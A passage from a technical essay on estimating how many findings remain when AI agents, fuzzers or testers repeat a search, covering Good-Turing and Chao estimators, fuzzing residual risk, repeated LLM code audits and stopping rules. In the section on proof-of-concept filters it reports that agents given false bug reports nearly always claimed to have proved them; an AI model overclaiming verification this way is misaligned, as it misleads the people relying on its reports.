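An owner can estimate how likely the next find is to be new without knowing how many instances remain. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. If a sample of n observations contains s kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about s/n. Good's paper was about animal species, but according to *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

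### Leaving one report out

The five passes of the invented audit made 156 reports, counting repeats. The argument for the formula runs as follows:

1. Pick one of the 156 reports at random and set it aside.
2. Ask whether it would be new to someone who had only the other 155. It would be new only if no other report names the same finding, which makes that finding a singleton.
3. The audit has 20 singletons, so the report would be new in 20 cases out of 156, or 13%.
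4. A 157th report stands in nearly the same relation to the first 156, so its chance of being new is also about 13%.

This works however many findings exist and however rare they are, but it assumes the next report comes from the same kind of search as the others. The result is also slightly too high on average, because 156 reports cover a little more than 155 do.

### Reports and passes

An agent delivers its reports in batches of about 31, one per pass, and no batch names the same finding twice. For the owner, it is more useful to calculate how many findings would be lost by leaving out a whole pass, as the jackknife does. Of the findings from the five passes, 20 appeared in only one pass, so leaving out a pass loses 20/5 = 4 findings on average. A sixth pass should therefore bring about 4 new findings, compared with 1.5 from the exponential growth curve.

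The 4 is the expected number of new findings, not a probability. If findings turn up independently, an average of 4 means at least a 98% chance of finding something new. If they turn up in clusters, the chance can be much lower. For example, a pass with a 10% chance of finding 40 new items and a 90% chance of finding none also averages 4.

With few passes, the estimate can be well above the true figure. After two passes, the audit had 25 singletons, so the estimate for the third pass was 12.5 new findings, but that pass found 8. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, points out that the formula gives exactly the number of new findings from the last completed pass, averaged over all possible orders of the passes. The next pass should add somewhat less.

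Żatuchin sent 50 questions from shoppers and business buyers to six AI systems, 15 times each, and listed the companies named in the answers to each question. For each of the five systems without web search, 43 to 46 of the 50 lists still contained singletons after 15 answers, but the last answer added a new company to only 9 to 11 of the lists. One singleton in 15 answers implies an expected gain of 1/15 of a new company from the next answer, so the presence of singletons alone is a weak reason to continue.

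The study also shows that data processing can easily remove singletons. The original software ignored most one-word names that occurred only once in the pooled answers. When Żatuchin restored the ones that a classifier judged to be companies, the median list for Mistral Large grew from 31 companies to 38, and the share of the list that ten answers would have found fell from 94.3% to 89.7%. A harness that drops every finding reported only once, to reduce false findings, would make a sweep look complete in the same way. Checking the singletons is safer than dropping them. If 5 of the 20 in the audit turned out to be false, the expected gain from a sixth pass would fall from 4 findings to 3 true ones.

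### A lower bound on the total

The statistician Anne Chao used the findings that appear once or twice to put a minimum on the total. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give the formula for repeated searches, which document reviewers have also tried as a stopping rule:

N ≥ S + ((T − 1)/T) × Q₁²/(2Q₂)

T is the number of passes, S is the number of distinct findings so far, Q₁ is the number of findings that exactly one pass reported, and Q₂ is the number that exactly two passes reported. For the audit, the formula gives 60 + (4/5) × 20²/(2 × 12), or about 73, so at least 13 findings remain. If Q₂ is zero, Q₁(Q₁ − 1)/2 replaces Q₁²/(2Q₂).

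To see where the formula comes from, suppose that every finding has the same chance p of turning up in a pass, and let Q₀ be the number that all the passes missed. Then, on average,

Q₂/Q₁ = ((T − 1)/2) × p/(1 − p)

Q₁/Q₀ = T × p/(1 − p)

In the audit, Q₂/Q₁ is 12/20, so p/(1 − p) is 0.3 and p is about 23%. The second equation then gives Q₁/Q₀ = 1.5, so Q₀ is 20/1.5, or about 13.

In reality, some findings are harder to find than others, and the ones that every pass missed tend to be the hardest. Their p/(1 − p) is therefore below 0.3, and Q₀ must be larger than 13 to be consistent with 20 singletons. Chao proved this with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which in this case states that

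Σ(1 − pᵢ)^T × Σpᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)^(T−2) ≥ [Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(T−1)]²

where pᵢ is the chance that a pass reports item i. Apart from constants, the three sums are the expected values of Q₀, Q₂ and Q₁. The two sides are equal only if every item is equally easy to find.

The bound can be close to the truth or far below it. In the earlier example of 50 obvious and 50 obscure calls, five passes would give a bound of about 97, closer to the true 100 than either jackknife estimate. The formula's assumption nearly holds for the missed calls, because almost all of them are equally obscure. Adding 100 calls that each pass has only a 1% chance of finding would raise the true total to 200, but the bound only to about 119.

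The formula also refines the forecast for the sixth pass. If about 13 findings remain and each pass finds 23% of those left, the sixth should add about 3, not 4. The next five passes together should add about 10. Ecologists' rule of thumb is to extrapolate to no more than double the sample size, which for this audit means forecasting at most five more passes.

The audit's recall is probably lower than 60/73, or 82%, because 73 is a minimum. Żatuchin also found that for Sonar, the one system with web search, 12 of the 50 lists had one singleton, a company that appeared in only one of 15 answers, and no company that appeared in exactly two. The formula then adds nothing to the total, so the list appears complete despite the singleton.

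### Species and program paths

Böhme's *STADS* brought these estimates to fuzzing, which is automated testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like an animal an ecologist catches. Its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the code.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images:

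| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths that only one input took | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

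A tester who relied on the time since the last new path might have stopped after 12 hours and continued after 24, although the singletons supported the opposite decisions. In this run, estimates based on that waiting time sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A rule that ends a sweep after a few passes without new findings has the same problem, because it uses only the latest results.

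The estimate of the total number of paths was less stable than the estimated chance of finding a new one. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, and those at 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. Chao's inequality holds on average, so the estimated minimum from a single run can be too high.

*STADS* extends the method to the common case where a fuzzer has found no bugs. If crashing inputs count as separate species, any input that would reveal a bug must then belong to a species the fuzzer has not yet seen. The chance that the next input reveals a bug, which testers call the residual risk, is therefore at most the chance that it belongs to a new species.

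### Finds that come in clusters

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that counting singletons can greatly exaggerate this risk. One input can run through hundreds of new pieces of code, because reaching the first piece leads to the rest. In their example, the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. The ratio of singletons to inputs becomes 1,021/100, or about 10, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

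They correct this by counting the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons themselves. In the illustration, only 3 of the 100 inputs do, so the estimated chance is 3%. They tested both estimates on eight real programs. For the database program SQLite, they set a target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of new code. The actual chance fell to that target after about 5.5 hours. Stopping on the new estimate would have ended the test after 5.8 hours, while the singleton ratio was still above the target when the test ended at 24 hours.

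Agents can produce clusters too, for example when one pass opens a neglected folder and reports a dozen calls in it. But the corrected estimate needs many passes. If each of the five passes in the audit contains a singleton, the estimate is 5/5, a 100% chance that a sixth pass finds something new. The true chance may be high, but five passes are too few to show that it is 100%.

### Searchers that learn

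The leave-one-out argument also requires each item's chance of turning up to stay the same. Many fuzzers break this assumption because they keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it, which makes nearby code easier to reach later. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the share of statements covered rose from 70.5% to 83.3% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, against a forecast of 71.7%.

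Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates greatly underestimate the risk for greybox fuzzers. A tester who stops when the estimate falls to the permitted risk might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it. One of their corrections counts only singletons that have appeared since the fuzzer last changed its collection of inputs. Another makes a separate estimate for each input that the fuzzer varies, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

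An agent that reads the earlier reports is also a searcher that learns. If the harness gives it the 60 known findings and tells it to look for others, it won't repeat any, and nearly everything it reports will be a singleton. This may be a good way to find more, but the owner can't include such a pass in the ratio. The owner can use the audit's five passes because each started from scratch.

### False peaks

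Estimating the most code a fuzzer could ever reach is harder. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, looked at week-long tests of 32 programs and could identify a ceiling in only one. They then tried seven estimators, including Chao's and the jackknife, on six real-world programs. The table shows two of these, with averages over 30 runs. Coverage is measured in basic blocks, stretches of code without branches.

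| Program | Time | Blocks covered | Range of the seven estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15 minutes | 13,900 | 13,943–13,992 |
| | 3 hours | 15,087 | 15,133–16,012 |
| | 1 day | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 |
| | 1 week | 22,555 | 22,685–75,424 |
| jsoncpp | 3 hours | 1,095 | 1,095 |
| | 1 day | 1,113 | 1,113 |
| | 1 week | 1,124 | 1,124 |

Liyanage and colleagues call these estimates "false peaks", after the places that climbers mistake for a summit. With jsoncpp, all seven estimators indicated after three hours, and again after a day, that nothing was left to find, but the fuzzer found more both times. Agreement among these methods is weak evidence that nothing is left, since they all rely on the same counts of rare items.

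The researchers also simulated testing with fixed probabilities and a known maximum. The early estimates were still too low, so learning by the fuzzer does not fully explain the error. The estimates became accurate only as the search approached the maximum. On five small programs with a known maximum, the jackknife did best.

Chao explains that the estimate is only a minimum because any number of unseen species can share the remaining probability. In the audit, the 13% chance that the next report is new could be split among 13 findings that are moderately hard to find or among thousands that are each extremely rare. The next few passes would look much the same in either case, so the chance of a new find is easier to estimate than the total number of findings.

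Researchers are still looking for a way to tell when an estimated maximum is reliable. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test one proposed rule, which is to trust the estimate once singletons no longer outnumber the items seen exactly twice. The audit has 20 singletons and 12 items seen twice, so it has not reached that point. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) use another check, regrouping the same inputs into larger or smaller batches. In theory this should leave the estimate unchanged, so a large change suggests that the estimate may be unreliable.

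### The chance that a user meets an unseen defect

The same ratio can be applied to reports from users instead of results from a testing tool. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, treat each report from a trial release as a random user running into a defect. If 12 defects appear only once in 1,000 reports, they put the chance that the next user runs into an unseen defect at no more than 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

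They call s/n an upper bound because it treats every singleton as a sign of unseen defects, though some singletons are fairly common defects that happened to appear once. But their proof shows only that the estimate is high enough on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects:

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance | Samples in which the estimate was at or above the truth |
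|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

With 25 or 50 reports, the "upper bound" was below the true chance of a new find in nearly half of the samples. The improvement at 100 reports comes mostly from samples that already contain all 20 defects. The true chance in those samples is zero, so no estimate can be too low.

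A developer who has to promise a maximum risk needs a high-probability bound, which adds a margin to the estimate so that the result is too low in at most, say, 5% of samples. Böhme cites a result in *STADS* that gives a simple bound: the average squared error of s/n is less than 1/n. By a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, adding 4.36/√n to s/n is then enough for 95% confidence. The margin is about 4 percentage points for 10,000 independent observations but 35 points for 156, which would raise the audit's 13% to 48% even if its reports were independent, which they are not. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point to more refined inequalities but do not apply them in their simulation.

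The method also needs a record of how many users ran into each defect. Public bug archives don't provide this, because people tend to file a defect once, however many users it affects. A merged list of findings has the same flaw unless the harness records every pass that reported each finding.

Fixing defects can also make the estimate out of date. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate also covers defects hidden behind other defects, since users can't reach them. This is true of the program as it stands, but developers usually fix known defects before release. Suppose 30% of trial users report the same crash on the sign-in screen. The crash is not a singleton, so it adds nothing to the estimate. Once the developers fix it, those users get past that screen and may meet defects that nobody had been able to reach. The developers would need new reports from the repaired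 version to update the estimate.

The ratio applies only to the searcher whose finds were counted. The audit's 13% is the chance that this agent's next report is new. It is not the chance that an attacker finds an unsafe call the agent missed, because an attacker may search differently.

### What the searcher can never find

All these estimates leave out anything the searcher has no chance of finding. Böhme compares this with a net that cannot catch species smaller than its mesh. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a related limit in the checker that decides whether a test has revealed a fault. A checker for memory errors does not recognize an input that gives an attacker extra privileges, so even a very low estimated risk gives no assurance about that kind of attack.

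Suppose the invented repository also contains 40 unsafe calls made through an in-house function that the agent always treats as safe. No pass reports them, so the numbers of singletons and repeated findings stay the same. The owner would still calculate a 13% chance that the next report is a new finding, about 4 new findings for the next pass and a minimum total of 73. That minimum is still valid, but it doesn't include the 40 hidden calls.

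Nearly identical passes, like those of Dong's auditor, produce almost no items found only once, so the estimated chance of a new find is close to zero even if a different prompt or model would find many more.

When the owner switches to a different searcher, the new searcher's singletons need a separate count. After one pass, all its findings are singletons, so if it reports 30, the formula predicts another 30 from the second pass, whatever the repository contains. The ratio is informative only after at least two passes, and preferably several more.

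## What repeated agent audits show about these estimates

Each of these estimates assumes something about how a search varies from one pass to the next. In 2026, several groups had agents audit the same code many times, and their records can be used to test those assumptions.

The largest record comes from Paina and colleagues, who ran their full harness ten times with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five times with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, each run being a complete audit of all 20 repositories. Luna's runs were similar in size and quality, averaging 2,636 findings with recall that varied by about half a percentage point, but the findings themselves varied far more. On average, only 57% of one Luna run's findings appeared in another run, compared with 63% for Muse Spark. After five Luna runs the merged list held 5,689 findings, and after ten it held 7,472.

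Merging the lists of findings cost more than producing them. A Luna run cost about $15, but removing the duplicates from ten runs meant comparing 180,287 pairs of findings, which cost $1,007.

### Three models of the ten runs

Paina and colleagues counted how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten, then fitted three models to those counts. The M0 model from capture-recapture assumes a finite pool of findings, each with the same chance of turning up in a run. The beta-binomial model also assumes a finite pool, but lets the chances differ between findings. The stable-beta process assumes an unlimited number of findings, of which a few are common and increasingly many have lower and lower chances of turning up.

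| Model | Pool of findings | Probability of so poor a fit, Luna | Probability of so poor a fit, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | Finite | Below 10⁻⁹⁹ | Below 10⁻⁹⁹ |
| Beta-binomial | Finite | About 10⁻⁸² | About 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| Stable-beta process | Infinite | 0.064 | 0.36 |

Each probability is how often chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the model were right. These probabilities rule out both finite models but not the stable-beta process, although it passes only narrowly for Luna.

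The equal-chance model underestimates how many findings appear in only one of ten runs and how many appear in all ten. Its fit assumes a pool of 7,577 findings, each with a 35% chance of appearing in any given run. That predicts about 560 findings in exactly one run and fewer than one finding in all ten. The stable-beta fit, which follows the real counts closely, predicts about 2,950 findings in exactly one run and 555 in all ten.

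In the stable-beta process, the number of findings whose chance of turning up in a run is close to p is proportional to

p^(−1−σ) × (1 − p)^(c+σ−1)

Three parameters describe a searcher:

- α is the expected number of findings in one run. For Luna it is 2,644.
- c controls how much the runs overlap, and a higher value means less overlap. For Luna it is 0.254.
- σ controls how many rare findings there are. For Luna it is 0.287.

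On average, a second run repeats a share (1 − σ)/(1 + c) of the first run's findings. For Luna this is 57%, which matches the observed share. When σ is zero or more, the total number of findings is infinite because the number of findings grows so quickly as p approaches zero. Each run still reports a limited number, because the findings' chances of being reported add up to α.

### Forecasting the eleventh run

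The expected number of new findings follows from the parameters by a simple rule. The first run brings α new findings, and run r + 1 brings

(r − 1 + c + σ)/(r + c)

times as many as run r. For Luna, the second run should add 2,644 × 0.541/1.254, or about 1,141 new findings, the third about 780 and the tenth about 295. Summing the first ten gives 7,472, the same as the observed total. The eleventh run should add about 275, or roughly 14 per repository.

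If the fit continues to hold, run 44 would be the first to add fewer than 100 findings. By then the list would contain about 12,700.

A Goel-Okumoto curve through the same data gives a very different forecast. It has two unknowns, so the five-run and ten-run totals are enough to fix it. The ratio 7,472/5,689 equals 1 + e^(−5b), which makes b about 0.232 and the ceiling a about 8,290. The curve can be checked against the first run, and it does badly:

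| | New findings in run 1 | New findings in run 11 | First run to add fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 1,716 | 169 | 14 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 2,331 | 254 | 29 |
| Stable-beta process | 2,644 | 275 | 44 |

Real runs averaged 2,636 findings each, about 50% more than the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts for the first run. The curve assumes that all findings are equally easy to detect, so it can't reproduce both a large first run and a slow decline in new findings afterward. The Musa-Okumoto curve, which sets no limit on the total number of findings, comes much closer. The comparison gives the stable-beta process some advantage, because its parameters come from the full table of repeats rather than from two totals.

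Chao's minimum also rises with more runs, from about 8,200 after five to about 11,000 after ten when calculated from the counts that the stable-beta fit implies. Both figures may be valid minimums, but an owner who took the first as an estimate of the total would have expected about 2,500 more findings after the fifth run, and the next five runs alone found 1,783.

### An endless list in a finite program

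The rule "stop when a run finds nothing new" would almost never end the search under the stable-beta fit. Taken literally, the fit implies that it would take roughly 46,000 runs before a run had an even chance of finding nothing new.

A repository contains only so many bugs, however. Paina and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the code has U real bugs and the merged list has K findings, with duplicates removed. At most U of the findings can be real, so

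share of false findings ≥ 1 − U/K

If the 20 repositories held 10,000 real bugs, at least 21% of a list of 12,700 would be false. As K grows without limit, the false share approaches 100%. Nobody can calculate the bound for the actual repositories, because that requires an upper limit on U and the maintainers' fixes give only a lower limit. Paina and colleagues define a bug as a defect that a maintainer would fix if given the fix, so "false" includes harmless oddities that are really in the code.

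The list may not be literally endless. The test rejected two particular finite models, but another finite model with enough rare findings might fit as well. Ten runs provide almost no information about findings that have a one in 10,000 chance of turning up in a run.

Merging errors could also keep a list growing. In testing, the AI judge that merged the lists missed 2.4% of true matches. About 2,370 of the findings in an eleventh Luna run should be repeats. If the judge missed 2.4% of those, nearly 60 of the apparently new findings would be old ones in different words. These errors would continue at about the same rate even after the list contained every real finding.

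The invented audit shows how little five passes can settle. An endless process with σ = 0 fits it well, but so does a finite pool of about 218 findings with unequal chances:

| Number of passes that reported the finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the audit | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Endless supply | 21.6 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Pool of 218 | 20.1 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 9.8 |

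The two models disagree completely about the total, yet they forecast 3.6 and 3.2 new findings for the sixth pass.

### How many of the findings are real

Most findings the agents reported in a single run seem to be real. Across nine models, the panel of AI judges confirmed 96% of the sampled findings that matched a maintainer's fix and 84% of those that did not. These rates seem hard to reconcile with the idea that the list must fill with false findings.

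The two results are compatible because the judges sampled findings from single runs, while the bound applies to the merged list, where rare findings make up a larger share. By the stable-beta fit, findings that only one of ten Luna runs reports (singletons) are about 11% of a single run but 39% of the ten-run list. A sample of 100 findings from one run would therefore contain about 11 singletons. The judges rejected 10 of the 100 Luna findings and could not decide on 5, so most of the singletons could be false, though nobody has shown that the rejected findings were singletons. Judging a separate sample of singletons would settle this.

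The judges were also more generous than a person. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same findings without seeing the verdicts:

| | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 103 | 34 | 43 |
| AI judges | 147 | 24 | 9 |

The judges and the researcher agreed on 93% of the findings on which both reached a verdict. In all nine disagreements, the judges confirmed a finding that the researcher had rejected. The judges also confirmed 35 of the 43 findings the researcher was unsure about.

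### Keeping only what recurs

One way to filter findings is to keep only those that several runs report. For Luna, keeping only the findings that all ten runs reported raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%, measured against the bugs that maintainers fixed. Combining all findings from the five Muse Spark runs raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%, but the list was about twice as long. An owner can choose a balance between precision and recall by setting how many runs must agree.

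The gain in precision looks small partly because a reported bug counted as correct only if maintainers fixed it within 18 months. Fixing all the bugs would take them five to ten years, so even a perfect bug finder would reach only an estimated 26% to 47%.

Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found a similar mix of stable and unstable findings in security audits of ten small JavaScript projects. They ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, all from before mid-2026, five times on each project. Their reference set was the output of Snyk Code, a conventional code scanner that gives the same result every time. The agents matched 158 reference findings, counted separately for each configuration, and reported 134 of these in all five runs. Their other 161 findings were much less stable:

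| Number of runs that reported the finding | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings outside the reference set | 80 | 24 | 23 | 12 | 22 |

By Chao's formula, the same configurations would eventually report at least 107 more such findings. The instability varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort reported 37 of its 60 extra findings only once, while Opus 4.6 at medium effort had five extra findings and reported each at least twice.

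This study can't show that stable findings are true and unstable ones false. Snyk sells the scanner that defined the reference set, and the researchers acknowledge that treating the scanner's output as the truth would be circular. The scoring also made matched findings look more stable. A match needed only the right type of vulnerability, while an unmatched finding counted as repeated only if the file and line were the same too. If an agent reported one unmatched flaw at line 40 and then at line 41, the flaw would count as two findings that each appeared once.

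Two cases from the study show that agents can repeat a false finding as consistently as a true one, so recurrence does not prove a finding true. In one project, all 25 agent runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw in a line that does run an unsafe query, and Snyk Code had missed it.

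An owner may be able to identify the stable findings from a single run. *The History Is the Detector* reports that when an agent had flagged the same place more than once within a run, all ten runs agreed on it 73.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for places flagged once.

### Other models tend to find the same bugs

Agents built on models from different companies tend to find and miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues grouped the maintainers' bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found them, then checked how often other models found the bugs in each group. Other models found 5% of the bugs that no Luna run had found and 87% of those that all nine had found. If each model had found a random selection of the bugs of each type, the figure would have been between 12% and 17% for every group.

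Such agreement on the easier bugs pushes an overlap estimate down.

Momeu and Sen audited one Rust package 24 times, using Claude Opus 5.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with different amounts of guidance. The audits found 51 distinct defects that nobody had reported publicly. Fifteen of these turned up in only one audit each. With the fullest guidance, three Claude audits found 26 of the defects between them and three DeepSeek audits found 25, with 18 found by both models. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 26 × 25/18, or about 36. The two models had already found 33 together, so an owner would have concluded that about 3 remained, but the other audits in the study found 18 more.

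Part of the error may come from differences in scope. The audits with the fullest guidance were limited to three kinds of defect, while some of the others could report anything, including crashes and memory leaks. False findings do not explain the error, since they would have raised the estimate and the judge considered only one of 838 findings false.

Repeating one configuration gives the same impression of near completeness. The table applies Chao's formula to the three audits in each of six configurations:

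| Model and guidance | Defects found in three audits | Chao's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, three objectives named | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek, no guidance | 23 | 30 |
| DeepSeek, all guidance | 25 | 28 |
| Claude, all guidance | 26 | 32 |
| Claude, no guidance | 32 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, target number of findings | 38 | 41 |

All the minimums are below the 51 known defects, as they should be, but the top row's would have misled an owner most. Nothing in those three audits suggested that any defects were left to find, yet the same model, given all the guidance and the same three objectives, found 25.

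Repeated audits by different models can all miss the same vulnerability. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with a known vulnerability, using five prompts and running each combination three times. One plugin let an attacker store a harmful script in a web page. None of the 90 reports on that plugin mentioned the flaw, although two of the five prompts named its type, so comparing the reports could not have revealed the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same result in all three repeats for 95% of its combinations of plugin and prompt, but it also had the most vulnerabilities that it missed every time.

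### When the candidates are fixed in advance

Unlike in Luna's runs, the agents in the ten runs in *The History Is the Detector* could report only places on a fixed list. IBM's researchers had turned the fixes for past vulnerabilities into 1,033 rules, such as one for text from outside the program that reaches a system command. Ordinary software then listed every place in the Pillow image library that matched a rule and filtered out the clearly harmless ones. This left 8,115 candidates, and in every run a small model, gpt-5-mini, judged each one.

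The ten runs produced 243 distinct findings. Of these, 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. Using Chao's formula, the researchers estimated that runs like these could find about 302 in total, so the ten runs had found about 80% of them. On average, three runs would have found 76% of the 243, and five runs would have found 86%.

A total makes more sense here than for Luna, since the list can never exceed 8,115. But 302 is an estimate of how many places this model might flag if it judged the same candidates repeatedly, not of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has, as the researchers point out. They deliberately chose an old version with 21 vulnerabilities that became public later. Only five of these were among the candidates, and the ten runs flagged four. No rule or listed place covered 14 of the other 16, and the filter had removed the remaining two. The runs found about 80% of the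 estimated total but 19% of the known vulnerabilities.

Stronger models did not reveal the gap either. The researchers gave the same candidates to GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The ten gpt-5-mini runs had already found 97% to 99% of what each of these models reported. Treating the ten runs as one search and a stronger model as another gives an estimated total of 245 to 251, well below the 302 from Chao's formula. However, all the models used the same rules and candidates.

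Changing the whole method made more difference. The same researchers compared their system with three other agent harnesses on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, using 64 vulnerabilities that the vendor later disclosed. Their system found 35 with two models combined. The other three harnesses together found eight that it had missed, although the best of them found only 22 in total. No system found the remaining 21, including four in assembly code and a header file that none of the harnesses could parse.

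The ten Pillow runs also show that an agent's decisions can be correlated. The model judged candidates in small batches, and its verdict on a candidate sometimes changed between runs. The 509 candidates with conflicting verdicts were in only 153 of the 1,345 batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together, so new findings come in clusters.

### Does finding bugs with models have a plateau?

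In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that model-based bug detection "does not have a plateau", because a model can keep finding new paths and unusual cases by reasoning. They contrast this with fuzzing, which can test only the parts of a program it manages to run. They illustrate the claim with a sketch but did not measure it.

Luna's runs support the claim for findings, but not for real bugs. The list of findings was still growing after ten runs, but more and more slowly. Under the stable-beta fit, ten more runs would lengthen it by about 29%, and each later doubling of the number of runs would add a smaller percentage, falling towards 22%. If the same search is repeated, the number of real bugs found must eventually level off because a program has only so many. A better model or new instructions can raise that level, as the Rust audits showed.

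Zhao and colleagues accept that much of a long list of bug reports will be false and propose to filter it with proofs of concept, which are scripts, commands or inputs that trigger the reported bug. One agent checks the report against the code, a second tries to write a proof of concept, and a third reruns it in a fresh environment without seeing the second agent's reasoning. In a campaign on 12 large programs, the filter helped three people reduce about 2,700 reports to 121 new bugs. Developers have confirmed 108 of these and fixed 92.

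To test the filter, the researchers used 96 true reports and 96 false ones:

| | True reports with a valid proof | False reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 43 of 96 | 4 of 96 |
| Claude Code with the filter | 62 of 96 | 82 of 96 |
| Codex alone | 47 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| Codex with the filter | 61 of 96 | 92 of 96 |

Without the extra checks, agents given a false report nearly always claimed to have proved it. Asking an agent to prove its own finding is therefore a poor filter unless something else runs the proof. The test slightly favors the new system, because it had already rejected half of the false reports during the campaign. The system did about equally well on the other half, which came from public bug trackers.

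Even a good filter lets through many false findings if nearly everything on the list is false. At one point in the campaign, the researchers knew of 48 true bugs in 1,214 reports, or about 4%. If 40 of 1,000 reports were true, then at the rates in the table, the Codex version would produce about 25 valid proofs for the true reports and 40 faulty proofs for the false ones. The Claude version would produce about 26 and 140. A person would then have to check 65 or 166 proofs instead of 1,000 reports.

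The filter also discards about a third of the true reports. Some bugs are hard to trigger in a test environment, so a missing proof is weak evidence against them. In the Rust audits, Momeu and Sen examined 505 findings about defects that a checking tool had confirmed in at least one audit. In 231 of these, the agent had run nothing and relied on reading the code or an existing report, but the judge considered all of them real. Demanding evidence may also make agents less productive. With rules about evidence and no other guidance, DeepSeek found 2, 7 and 9 unreported defects in three audits, compared with 18, 0 and 14 with no guidance. Across all the audits, graders disagreed with 104 of the agents' 716 decisions to drop a suspected defect, mostly because the defect was real and the agent had left it undecided for lack of a working demonstration.

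IBM's researchers separate findings that failed testing from those not yet tested. Across 14 programs, their system made 2,933 findings by reading code, then tried to trigger the problem in 2,125 of them. It obtained evidence from a running program for 644, rejected 1,099 and left 382 with only an argument from the code. The other 808 had not yet been tested. An owner who kept only the 644 would have a much cleaner list, but would be treating 1,190 undecided findings as false.

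## Deciding whether another pass is worth its cost

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to end a process that has a cost to continue. Its simplest rule, the one-step rule, compares stopping now with taking one more step and then stopping. Under this rule, the owner of a sweep should run another pass as long as the expected value of the new findings exceeds the cost of the pass.

Suppose a pass over the invented repository costs $60 and checking each new finding costs $10 in someone's time. If 80% of new findings are true and a true one is worth $40 to the owner, a new finding is worth 0.8 × 40 − 10 = $22 on average after the cost of checking. The pass pays for itself if it produces more than 60/22, or about 2.7, new findings.

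The forecasts for the sixth pass fall on both sides of that number (the values use unrounded forecasts):

| Basis of the forecast | Expected new findings | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto curve | 1.5 | $34 | Stop |
| Goel-Okumoto curve, corrected for its past errors | 2.6 | $58 | Stop |
| Chao's formula | 3.1 | $68 | Run |
| Musa-Okumoto curve | 3.5 | $78 | Run |
| Singletons per pass | 4 | $88 | Run |

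Whether to run another pass therefore depends on the choice of estimator. The audit's history is evidence against the estimator in the first row, the Goel-Okumoto curve. After four passes, the curve forecast 2.1 new findings from a fifth, worth $46, so an owner who relied on it would have stopped. The fifth pass found four, worth $88.

But a wrong decision this close to the threshold costs little. If the Musa-Okumoto curve is right, the sixth and seventh passes are worth running and the eighth is not, but together they gain only $24 more than they cost. If the exponential curve is right, running both loses $67, but an owner who refits the curve after the sixth pass can stop there and lose only $26.

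### When looking one pass ahead is enough

The one-step rule compares stopping now with stopping after one more pass. If the estimates are correct, an agent is always right to continue when the rule favors it, because even stopping after that pass is better than stopping now. But the agent can stop too early, because the rule ignores later passes. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which the reward is 1 for stopping at once, 0 for stopping after one step, and 2 for stopping after two steps. An agent following the rule would stop at once and miss the reward of 2.

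The same thing can happen when an agent works through a repository in order. Suppose the next directory holds generated code with nothing to find, and the one after it holds payment code with an expected ten findings. At $60 per directory, an agent following the one-step rule stops before the generated code, even though reading both directories would cost $120 and return $220.

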